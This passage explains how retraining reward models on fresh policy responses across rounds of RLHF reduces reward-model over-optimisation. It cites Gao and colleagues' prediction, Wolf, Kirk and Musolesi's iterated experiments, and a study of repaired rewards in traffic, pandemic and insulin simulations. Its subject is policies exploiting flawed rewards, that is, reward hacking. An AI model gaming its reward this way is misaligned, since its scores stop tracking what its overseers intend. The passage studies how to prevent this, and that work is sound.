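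### Retraining on fresh responses

Collecting more labels for the starting policy's responses won't keep a reward model accurate indefinitely as training changes the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that if a reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, the version that best fits the starting policy's responses generally differs from the one that best fits a later policy's. Even unlimited data from the starting policy would only give a more precise estimate of the first version.

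The direct solution is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score would be β*d* log *k* higher than with one round. Going from one round to four would therefore raise the score as much as going from four to 16.

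Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label 1,000 prompts per round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the gap between the reward and the gold score had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

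Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. By the fourth round that meant four times as much data, which would have helped even if the responses had not been fresh. But reward models trained only on the latest round's labels also prevented the collapse, with no more data than the first one had. Fresh responses therefore seem to help even when the amount of data stays the same.

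The policy's starting point mattered too. Restarting each round from the original supervised model worked best. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy instead, it failed to recover from over-optimisation, even with a new reward model. Prolonged training had left the policy with too little variety in its responses, so it no longer wrote good responses that a better reward model could have rewarded.

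A repaired reward may also stay reliable only for about as much training as was used to repair it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired rewards to train new policies from scratch in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and the policies were nearly optimal in all three. But when training on the insulin task ran much longer than it had during the repair, the policy got worse again.
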